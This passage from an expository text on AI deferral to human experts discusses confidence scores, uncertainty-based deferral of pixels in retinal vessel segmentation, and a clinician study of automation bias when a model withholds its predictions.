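A disappointing deferral curve can therefore have two causes, which a designer can tell apart by checking the deferred cases on labelled data. If those cases contain barely more errors than a random sample, as with Kev 9B, the system needs a better confidence score. If they contain many errors but the expert does no better on them, as with Gemma, the system needs a different expert. Reading the first model's hidden states might improve the score, but it can't make the expert more accurate.

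### Deferring parts of an image

In image segmentation, a model labels every pixel, so a policy can defer parts of an image. Maganti tested this on photographs of the retina, with a model that marks blood vessels. The system measured uncertainty by test-time augmentation. It flipped and rotated the image, labeled each of six versions, and measured how much each pixel's labels varied.

One policy multiplied each pixel's uncertainty by how close its vessel probability was to 0.5, so it deferred borderline pixels first. It deferred 12.1% of the pixels and lowered the error rate on the rest from 6.4% to 2.9%. Deferring the most uncertain 25% of the pixels in each image lowered the error rate to 1.3%, about half as high, but a reviewer would have about twice as many pixels to check.

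On two retinal datasets that the model had not trained on, segmentation got worse, but the score ranked errors almost as well as on familiar images, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.835 compared with 0.850. Artificial noise and blur had a larger effect on the ranking. Even a mild version lowered the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648, and deferral then reduced the error rate by 7.9% instead of 45.6%. As in the glaucoma study, how well a score works on shifted data depends on the type of shift.

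These figures call for caution because they come from one small preprint with 20 main test images, and the results differ between its tables. The AUROC for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes on familiar images is 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another. Maganti also notes that the model sometimes confidently labels a thin vessel as background, and deferring uncertain pixels won't catch this error. No clinician used the deferral maps, which can consist of scattered pixels that would be awkward to review.

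### What people do with deferred cases

Most evaluations of deferral to people are simulations with old data. Researchers collect the model's and the experts' answers to the same cases separately, then use the expert's answer wherever the policy defers. This assumes that a doctor who knows the model has deferred will decide as they would without a model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or some combination. They had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every prediction from an AI model, and the other 134 saw "the model defers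 to you" in place of withheld predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their deferral policy was far better than a real one could be. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The experiment therefore measured how clinicians respond to deferral, not how well a confidence score finds errors.

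On the conditions where the policy would withhold a prediction, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the predictions, most of which were wrong. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew the model had deferred were significantly more likely than those without AI to fail to treat patients who needed it, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

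Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison. The clinicians worked from written cases, without a ward's time pressure or the chance to examine the patient.

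A simulation can miss this effect even if it predicts accuracy correctly. Suppose that in 100 deferred decisions, doctors working without AI would fail to treat 12 patients who need treatment and would treat 18 who don't. If deferral raises the first number to 18 and lowers the second to 12, accuracy is still 70%, but six more patients go without treatment they need. Jabbour and colleagues note that for acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

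Old data also can't show how experts respond to an unusual mix of cases. If a glaucoma policy defers mostly images that show the disease, the specialist's queue will contain far more glaucoma than the 3% in the original set, and the specialist may start to expect it. To learn the specialist's accuracy on deferred cases, a hospital has to measure it with the policy running and the deferral message on the screen, and count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones.
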